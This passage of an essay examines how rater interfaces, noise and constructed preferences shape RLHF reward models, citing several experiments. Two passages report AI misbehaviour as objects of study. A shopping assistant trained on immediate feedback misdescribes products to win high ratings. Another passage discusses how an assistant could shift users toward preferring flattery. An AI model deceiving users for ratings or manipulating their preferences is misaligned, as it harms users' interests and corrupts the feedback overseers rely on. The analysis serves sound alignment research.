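People with no view may also use a shortcut, such as always clicking on the left-hand reply or the longer one. Shuffling the positions makes the first habit harmless, because left-hand clicks then favour X and Y equally often. Length is harder to deal with because it is part of the text that the reward model scores. Suppose 30% of labels come from people who prefer the shorter reply 80% of the time, and the rest come from people with no view who click on the longer reply 65% of the time. The longer reply then receives 51.5% of the labels, so the model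 learns to score longer replies slightly higher. More data would make this result more certain, even though the raters who had a view usually preferred the shorter reply.

Length seems to influence real ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 replies from PRISM, a dataset of live conversations. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with people's scores as text-based measures of the qualities a survey had asked them about, such as factuality and creativity. The association with length partly reflected real preferences, since people who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their scores, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. A reward model that favours long replies may therefore have learned from raters' careless use of length as a shortcut,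 their real preference for longer replies, or both.

### The same replies under two interfaces

Constructed preferences raise a different problem, because the share of labels for X depends on how the company asks. Suppose 70% of raters prefer X when they see both replies side by side, but only 40% do when they see one after the other. How far the model scores X above or below the other reply then depends on how many labels come from each interface.

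| Labels from the side-by-side interface | Labels that favour X | Learned lead of X over Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

If fewer than one-third of the labels come from the side-by-side interface, Y ranks first. With an even mix, 100 labels would give X a lead of 0.20, plus or minus about 0.39, so X might appear to be behind. With 10,000 labels, the margin of error is 0.04 and X is clearly ahead, but only for that mix. If the company later collects 80% of its labels with the other interface, X's lead becomes −0.16, even though every rater still responds to each interface as before.

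Trained only on labels from the side-by-side interface, the model learns the same 0.85 lead for X whether raters had no prior preference, raters always preferred X but sometimes slipped, or half the labels were random clicks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their average chance of beating the other replies across all hidden contexts, which voting theorists call the Borda count. More common contexts therefore get more weight, regardless of how much is at stake in them.

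Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for students applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are richer, and including the information is worth -1 unit to each of them and 20 units to each poorer user. Including it is then worth 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the average value.

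If the interface were recorded and given to the reward model as an input, the model could learn a lead of 0.85 for one interface and −0.41 for the other. Developers would then know that the ranking depended on the interface, but they would still have to decide which score to use in training.

### Evidence from trained models

Lambert writes that researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle interface changes affect people's interactions with a model. His example is that users may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Only a few experiments have tracked how a change in the question or interface affects the trained model.

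Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to one of five screen layouts and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Each group judged the same 3,000 tweets. People labelled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech when both questions appeared on one screen, but 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language. Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on each group's labels. Agreement between the models' predictions about hate speech in new tweets ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

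But each group had different people, so models trained on two groups with the same layout would also have disagreed somewhat. The models were also no better at predicting new labels from their own layout than labels from the others. The layout clearly changed people's answers, but there is weaker evidence that the models learned different standards as a result.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested a smaller change. Their participants first learned how many points a delivery vehicle gained or lost by moving, collecting coins and reaching its destination. Three groups of nine then compared pairs of short routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A short route can earn more points than another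 but lead away from the destination, so the preferred route may depend on the question.

Asking about immediate outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards routes that had earned more points. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. With either new wording, the reward functions learned from the answers led to near-optimal driving more often, provided the learning method assumed that people judged routes the way the question encouraged. The researchers assessed that improvement from graphs rather than with a statistical test. Participants knew the points before being asked, and the three questions are not equivalent. The experiment shows that wording can affect a learned reward even when people have definite values to report, but it doesn't show that they constructed those values.

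The timing of the question can have a much larger effect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback that a simulated customer gave either right after the conversation or after a simulated purchase. With immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose during training while the value of the purchases to the customer fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. With feedback after the purchase, both satisfaction and value rose. But the customer was an AI model, and learning how a purchase turned out is a good reason to change a rating. Someone who already firmly wanted an 8K television would also lower her rating after learning that she hadn't bought one.

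AI raters can have this problem too. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) points out that an AI model may give the same labels each time under one task design but different labels under another.

None of these experiments trained a reward model for chatbot replies on labels from people whose interfaces differed only in some irrelevant way. Such differences could plausibly change what the model learns, but nobody has measured by how much in this setting.

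### Arbitrary levels and arbitrary trade-offs

The anchoring experiments suggest that having the same rater score both replies is one way to limit the effect of constructed preferences. An arbitrary number changed the prices people gave, but most people still ranked similar products in the same order. Suppose something equally arbitrary, such as the first reply a rater happened to score, leads one rater to give reply X 85 and reply Y 75, while another gives X 45 and Y 35. Both put X ten points ahead. If the first rater had scored only Y and the second only X, Y would have appeared 30 points better.

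When one rater compares both replies, her general tendency to score high or low cancels out. Pairwise labels may therefore be safer than absolute scores, especially if different people score different replies.

This protection fails when each reply is better in a different way. Choosing between a keyboard and $30 is also a comparison, but judging by the average prices in Ariely and colleagues' experiment, a typical student with a low number would have kept the money and one with a high number would have bought the keyboard.

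Raters face a similar choice when one reply is more tactful and another is more accurate. Suppose reply T has 8 points for tact and 5 for accuracy, while reply U has 5 for tact and 7 for accuracy. If a point of accuracy counts w times as much as a point of tact, T is worth 8 + 5w and U is worth 5 + 7w. A rater should prefer U only if w is above 1.5.

The rater may have no exact value for w, only a feeling that it lies between 1 and 2. Suppose she picks U for some trivial reason and keeps her later answers consistent with that choice. A hundred comparisons might then consistently imply that w is above 1.5. If she had picked T first, her answers might have implied just as consistently that w was below 1.5.

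A personalised reward model, which fits its scores to each user, could be trained on that first answer as if it reflected an existing preference. Two people with the same vague range for w could start on opposite sides of 1.5, and the model would learn to score blunt corrections higher for one and gentle evasions higher for the other. Testing them again a week later might not expose the error, because arbitrary price anchors can still affect answers weeks later. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether raters have stable preferences before building personalised models.

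So far, the gains from personalisation have been small. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight people gave to length, but they could not estimate these weights well from a median of six conversations per person. Personal information improved predictions of people's other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved them by 1.11 points.

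Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons are the wrong kind of data because they don't record how much a difference matters. Suppose one chatbot avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, and another has slightly better wording on two others. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method based only on such comparisons can always find the best model. Measuring how consistently people choose doesn't solve this problem, because nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone prefers accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives both improvements about the same score advantage.

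They therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments and report that training on them produced better chatbots than training on comparisons alone.

But anchors also affect the prices people give. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by their standard deviation, which would remove the effect of an anchor that doubled all of them, but not of one that changed how much she would pay for accuracy relative to tact. As a check on quality, they showed that a model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. Coherent but arbitrary prices could pass that test too, because it checks only whether prices are consistent with one another.

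### Swapping labels at random

Wu tested how well reward models learn from unreliable labels. Wu used 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

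The reward margin, the chosen reply's average lead over the rejected one, fell by half when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply scored higher, fell much more slowly. The table gives results for the smaller model. Its last column shows how often the model ranked two replies in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels.

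| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of random clicks | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs in the opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy will miss the damage. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of the gap between margin and accuracy. If X receives a share p of the labels and someone swaps a random share s of them, X's new share is

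p + s(1 − 2p)

X keeps its majority, and therefore its rank, as long as s is below one half. But its lead in reward shrinks as s rises. If raters originally favoured X by 90 to 10, the lead halves when s reaches about 19%. The smaller lead is correct in that case, because the labels have become less predictable.

The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy barely fell because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals may not have been caused by the swaps, since two models trained on the same labels can also disagree.

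Wu also tested whether the damaged models could still pick good replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the reply it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded that reply. Picking replies this way improved the grade by 0.335 when the labels were clean, but by roughly nothing when half were swapped. For every reward model, the highest score still rose as the number of candidates grew. That would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

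The labels in the 50% condition contained no information about which reply people preferred, yet the smaller model tended to rank replies by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The raters can't have taught it this, so the tendency probably came from the network itself. Training on random answers may therefore produce small differences in scores without making the model neutral.

Swapping labels on close pairs made the model reverse many more test pairs than swapping labels on clear ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed only 23%. This matters because people contradict themselves most often on close pairs.

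Random swaps are a reasonable model of slips and random clicks but a poor one of constructed preferences, because they don't depend on the wording or the interface and don't favour any kind of reply. Wu's swaps on close pairs are less random, but they reverse every selected label, whereas an interface might make people somewhat more likely to choose, say, the warmer reply.

A better simulation would change some labels to favour warmer replies and then test the model on labels collected with a different interface. Testing it on labels from the same interface would hide the problem, because a model that had learned the interface's influence would predict those labels more accurately.

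### When current methods are enough

Developers could reply that they don't need raters to have settled preferences. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference that developers can measure. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible. On this view, developers need large samples, better models of noise and pairs in which one reply is clearly better.

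This reply works for clear-cut judgments. If 97% of raters prefer X under one interface and 93% under another, X's lead is 3.48 or 2.59, and X ranks first under any mix of the two. For example, one of Whitfill and Slocum's raters compared a full answer about data structures with what looks like a spreadsheet error message. A rater who had never seen either response could still have a settled preference for answers over error messages. The same should hold when a rater can tell that one response is correct and the other isn't.

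The reply is less convincing when a rater must weigh tact against frankness or decide whether an answer about politics is neutral. In these cases, changing the interface could reverse the majority, and a larger sample would only measure the majority under the existing interface more precisely.

Choosing more informative comparisons could make this problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that ask raters about the pairs from which the reward model would learn most. The ranking of these pairs is often still uncertain, and they may be close pairs on which raters have no settled preference.

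Better models of noise can reveal some hidden context. The HH-RLHF dataset combines labels from people who chose the more helpful reply with labels from people who chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A standard model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one in 52% of cases when trained on the helpfulness labels, 4% when trained on the harmlessness labels, and 25% when trained on both.

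Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. One version, which was not told which instruction each rater had followed, attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the combined labels, compared with 11% for helpfulness alone and 23% for harmlessness alone. When another version used the low end of each reply's range, it scored the harmful reply higher in 13% of cases instead of 32%, and identified helpful replies just as accurately.

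But the method could detect the two instructions only because the dataset contained labels from both. If a company had shown every rater the replies side by side, its data would not show that 40% would have chosen X under the other interface. The 70% who chose X would look like ordinary evidence of a weak preference, however many labels the company collected.

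## Can a preference formed by being asked still guide training?

Companies can justify training on raters' feedback by saying that it makes a model serve what people want. If raters form their preferences while answering, a critic could attack that justification as follows:

1. Training on feedback is worthwhile because it makes a model serve what people want.
2. An answer shows what a person wants only if she wanted it before anyone asked.
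3. Before seeing two new replies, a rater has no preference between them.
4. So her answer doesn't show what she wants, and training on it doesn't serve what she wants.

A rater can't have ranked two replies she has never seen, but she may already want things that affect how she ranks them. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a study in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, set at $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group judged a death from alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as its standard, and the second group 0.89 times. These judgments imply a cost of about $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. Yet the two groups' averages for the 34 causes correlated at 0.94. People seem to have had firm views about which deaths were worse, but not about what a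 death was worth in dollars.

The loan rater likewise valued kindness and frankness before Monday, though she had not yet ranked A and B. If a third reply had told the user to forge his brother's signature, rejecting it would have served values she already held. The critic is right about trade-offs between good qualities but wrong about many other judgments of new replies.

The critic also assumes that a preference counts only if it existed before the question. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that rationality doesn't require people to have a value ready for every possible object, and that they can construct their preferences consistently. For example, a patient who learned today that she needs surgery had no preference between two operations yesterday, but her surgeon still respects the one she forms after they discuss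 the risks.

The comparison is limited because the patient is deciding about her own body, whereas the rater's answer affects the advice that strangers receive. The rater's right to make up her own mind doesn't give a company a reason to apply her answer to them.

A better reason is that her answer may predict what users will want. A restaurant tests a new soup on fifty diners to learn what its customers will enjoy, and the test is useful even if the diners had no opinion of the soup before tasting it. Her answer can be useful in the same way, provided she forms her preference roughly as users would. The loan rater may not, because she has just read forty long replies and has no brother who owes her money. A user's first reaction can also be a poor guide to what helps him, as it was for the simulated shoppers who gave high ratings to an assistant that misdescribed the products.

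### Building a preference well or badly

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code" for researchers who ask people to value things. They compare this work to architecture, which builds something new, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. Gregory and colleagues had drawn the same contrast a few years earlier. An architect has no existing building to match, but what she builds can still leak or collapse. The building code offers guidelines for limiting such faults in people's preferences, and it depends on whether the valuation is meant for prediction or design.

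Gregory and colleagues show why the purpose matters with the example of a survey asking residents how much they value a damaged habitat. If the survey is meant to predict a public vote on restoring the habitat, it should include everything that will sway voters, such as anger at the company that caused the damage. A survey used to calculate legal damages should exclude that anger, because blame doesn't affect the amount under the relevant law. Similarly, a company has to let flattery influence its raters if it wants to predict which replies users will like, but should try to keep that influence out when deciding how a chatbot ought to behave.

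To tell whether a context has informed a preference or distorted it, McKenzie and colleagues suggest checking whether the change in people's choices matches what those people could reasonably have learned from the context. In one experiment, people set salaries for two programmers who would work in an invented computer language. One had better grades (an average of 3.8 against 3.1) but had written only 10 programs in the language, while the other had written 70. People offered more to the one with better grades when they saw each candidate alone, and more to the experienced one when they saw both. The reversal is reasonable because people can't tell whether 70 programs in an unfamiliar language is a lot until they see a candidate with 10.

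A rater may likewise not know whether an answer about tenancy law is thorough until she sees a better one. If seeing the answers side by side changes her ranking for that reason, the company should trust the new ranking more, rather than let its reward model average the two. But reading forty long replies on other subjects teaches the loan rater almost nothing about what this user needs. If they push her towards the short reply, they have distorted her preference.

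### Five criteria and one pair of replies

Gregory and colleagues wrote for economists who ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price, such as a clean lake. The answers can help set the damages that a polluter owes. Gregory and colleagues think people care strongly about lakes but have no dollar value in mind, so the survey creates one. They propose five criteria for creating it defensibly. The table applies each criterion to the loan replies.

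| Criterion | Reason in environmental surveys | Application to the loan replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover the different kinds of value | People who give one overall price may overlook beauty, jobs or wildlife | Raters score kindness, frankness and respect for the user's own choice separately |
| Keep refusals low | In one study, 35% refused to name a price or said zero, though they valued cleaner air | The company asks raters why they skip a pair and removes the cause |
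| Exclude irrelevant matters | Legally, the source of the damage doesn't affect its value | The company shuffles the positions and hides which model wrote each reply |
| Separate facts from values | Experts describe the pollution, and residents say how much it matters | A specialist estimates how often such loans go unpaid, so raters needn't guess |
| Ask the right question | People resent stating what they would pay to repair damage that a polluter owes for | Raters say which reply would better help this user decide, whichever they enjoyed more |

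The criterion about refusals can mislead, because a form that forces raters to choose records random clicks instead of refusals. Raters who still have no preference after the company has fixed the question should be able to say so.

Gregory and colleagues propose a four-step method. An analyst first meets three to ten groups of affected people and lists everything that matters to them. The groups then score each outcome from 0 to 100 on each item and assign each item a weight. The analyst adds up the weighted scores and finally varies the numbers to see which ones change the result.

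Suppose people who have lent money to relatives, and people who have borrowed it, agree that kindness and frankness are what matter in the loan replies. The rater gives reply A 90 for kindness and 30 for frankness, and gives reply B 40 and 85. If kindness has weight w and frankness has weight 1 − w, then

value of A = 90w + 30(1 − w)

value of B = 40w + 85(1 − w)

A scores higher than B if w is above about 0.52, but the rater may only be able to place w between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, B wins by 67 to 54, and at 0.6, A wins by 66 to 58. The analyst should then record that her values don't determine whether A or B is better. An ordinary comparison would have produced a label for A or B despite the same uncertainty.

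The method checks answers for consistency in many ways. If someone says that one improvement matters twice as much as a second, and the second four times as much as a third, the first should matter eight times as much as the third. These checks catch slips, but not an arbitrary first answer that all the later ones agree with, as in the anchoring experiments.

Gregory and colleagues also suggest that the analyst go back to groups that disagree and look for small changes that each could accept. This may clear up misunderstandings, or it may produce agreement mainly because the analyst hoped for it. They concede that every method, including theirs, affects the values people express, but argue that theirs leaves a full record, so others can see what people took into account.

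A record makes faults easier to find but doesn't rule them out. Gregory and colleagues, discussing conventional surveys, offer a stricter standard: the results of a valid method aren't affected by things that shouldn't matter. To check this, two analysts could work with similar groups, start from different examples, and compare the weights they obtain. If the weights depended on the opening example, the method would have produced an orderly preference without a sound basis.

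The process is also slow and involves fewer than a hundred people, whereas reward models need many thousands of comparisons. A company couldn't use it for each pair of replies, but could use it to decide how to weigh values that often conflict, such as kindness and frankness, and then teach its raters to apply those weights.

### Teaching raters how to answer

When a company teaches raters how to judge, their answers partly reflect that teaching. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far teaching and other interventions can change answers. Besides the experiment on question wording, they ran four others in which people compared short routes in a delivery game. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

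People can judge a route by its points so far or by how good its driving decisions are. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. In three moves, one route collects two coins but ends nine moves away, for a score of −1. Another collects no coins and ends three moves away, for −3. The first route has more points so far, but the second has better driving decisions, because if the vehicle then takes the shortest path and finds no more coins, it finishes with 40 points after the first route and 44 after the second.

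Most reward learning methods assume that people judge by the points earned so far. In one study, researchers tried to get some participants to judge this way and others to judge the decisions instead, then compared both groups with participants they hadn't tried to influence.

| Intervention | Standard | People (with and without it) | Did answers move towards the standard? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
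| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing a number for each route | Points so far | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing a number for each route | Decisions | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | Points so far | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Teaching people to calculate it | Decisions | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then asking about another | Points so far | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
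| Teaching it in one game, then asking about another | Decisions | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question, in a game with random tunnels | Decisions | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |
| Rewording the question, in a game with random tunnels | Expected final result | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Yes |

In the first experiment, people saw either each route's points or how far it fell short of the best possible driving, and they used the number even though nobody told them to. A company couldn't do this with chatbot replies, because it would already need to know the correct reward. In the second experiment, which is more practical, people learned to calculate one of the two numbers, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs of routes. The researchers also worded the question differently for each group, so the lessons may not account for the whole effect.

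The other results are less encouraging. In a game about a spaceship, people who had learned to judge decisions in the delivery game did no better at applying the lesson than untaught people, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. In the version with random tunnels, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them think about the expected final result, but the question moved their answers significantly towards judging decisions. A company that rewords a question may therefore change its data in a direction it didn't intend. Here too, the researchers judged the learned rewards only from graphs.

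Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express an underlying reward without changing the reward itself. That is a fair description of the game, because people already knew the points and learned from a clearer question which of two definite things to report.

Even there, some of the teaching did more than clarify. In the spaceship game, untaught people followed the decision standard more closely than people taught to count points followed the points standard. Lessons in counting points probably moved people away from how they would otherwise have judged the routes. The researchers also give a reason for such lessons that has little to do with the raters, which is that an algorithm may learn more easily from simpler kinds of answers.

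People comparing chatbot replies have no table of points to consult. Suppose a company teaches one group of raters that frankness counts twice as much as kindness, and another group the reverse. With the scores above, the first group would prefer reply B by 70 to 50, and the second would prefer reply A by 70 to 55. Each group's labels would fit the model the company had assumed for it, but the good fit would show only that the raters had learned the weighting they were taught.

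The company would need other evidence to call this clarification. It could tell raters about both lessons and see whether they still accept the one they received, or ask them to judge new pairs some weeks later without instructions. If the answers depend on the lesson, the company has created the answers it collected. That may be acceptable if the affected people chose the weights openly, but the company shouldn't then present the labels as preferences it discovered, because they record a policy that raters applied.

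Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers under more than one standard. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, for example, but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way. For the loan replies, raters could say separately which one would comfort the user and which would lead him to a better decision, so that the labels would record any conflict between the two, which a single label would miss.

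### Targets other than an earlier preference

In 2025, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed aligning AI systems with norms appropriate to their roles rather than with people's existing preferences. On this view, the loan rater resembles an examiner marking an essay. She has to understand what a good adviser owes someone who asks about a loan, but she doesn't have to prefer A or B herself. An adviser shouldn't hide the risk or bully the user, whatever the rater enjoys reading.

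But such norms help least where raters are most likely to construct their preferences. For example, a good adviser should be both kind and frank, but the role doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other. People would also have to agree on the norms, and someone would have to ask them, so the wording and order of the questions would affect their answers here too.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems will influence their users' preferences anyway, so designers should govern how those preferences form. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to lasting values, and argue that people revise all of them partly through using AI systems. They want changes in people's values to remain coherent, rest on good evidence and win people's endorsement on reflection. Designers should also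 limit manipulation and leave people more capable of acting under uncertainty. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, for instance about smoking.

A user's endorsement of an influence can itself be a result of that influence. After a year with a flattering assistant, a user may sincerely say, on reflection, that he values flattery. Someone then has to decide whether his reflection was good enough. An AI company would be making that decision about private conversations in which it has a commercial interest, whereas a health ministry runs its campaigns in public and answers to a government that voters can remove.

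In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined systems that can influence the preferences people use to score them. This influence matters for training. Suppose a user scores frank advice 6 out of 10 and flattery 5. After a month of flattery, he scores flattery 9 and frank advice 4. If he gets frank advice for that month instead, he keeps scoring it 6.

| Scores used over twelve months | Total for frank advice | Total for flattery |
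| --- | --- | --- |
| Those he gives each month | 72 | 104 |
| His original scores | 72 | 60 |
| His scores after a month of flattery | 48 | 108 |

If an assistant led a user who originally preferred frank advice to prefer flattery, training on the scores he gives each month would favour flattery. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither. The choice is harder here because the assistant caused the later preference.

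Using only his original scores would remove the incentive to change his preferences, but it would also penalise a tutor whose student comes to enjoy difficult proofs. Knowing that a system influenced someone therefore isn't enough. Developers also need a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and they can't rely on the preferences alone for this, because the earlier and later preferences may conflict on which changes are good.

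### A judgment as evidence about the reply

A developer could grant that raters had no earlier preferences and argue that their ratings are no less useful for training. On this view, when a rater notices that a reply is wrong, confusing or rude, her judgment is evidence of the reply's quality whether or not she wanted anything beforehand.

Combining several raters' answers works well for errors that someone can check. Suppose one reply gives the correct dose of a medicine and the other doesn't, and each rater independently picks the correct one 70% of the time. A majority of eleven raters will then be right about 92% of the time. The company training the model can also check their answers against a medical reference instead of assuming they are reliable. If the wrong reply sounds so fluent that each rater picks the correct one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 25% of the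 time, and adding raters will make the majority even less accurate. In that case, the company should give raters the facts, as Gregory and colleagues recommend, or let experts judge.

Clarity is also a good case, because a reader's difficulty is part of what makes an explanation unclear. The company can test a reader's judgment by asking her to use the explanation, for instance to fill in a form. The main risk is that the raters know more than the users, since an explanation that satisfies a nurse may confuse her patients.

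When contested values are involved, raters may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an answer on abortion is neutral, or how bluntly to discuss the brother's debts. The company then has no reference book or completed form to check their answers against. Some philosophers would say that one side is still correct, but the company would need a reason to think its raters can tell which. A majority among the raters is a weak reason if a different interface would reverse it.

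The majority's answer is harder to defend as the result of a fair procedure than an election result is. We accept elections, even though some voters make up their minds in the booth, largely because the people who have to live with the result can take part, know the rules and can vote again. The company hires the raters and words their questions, and the man who asked about his brother's loan has no say in either.
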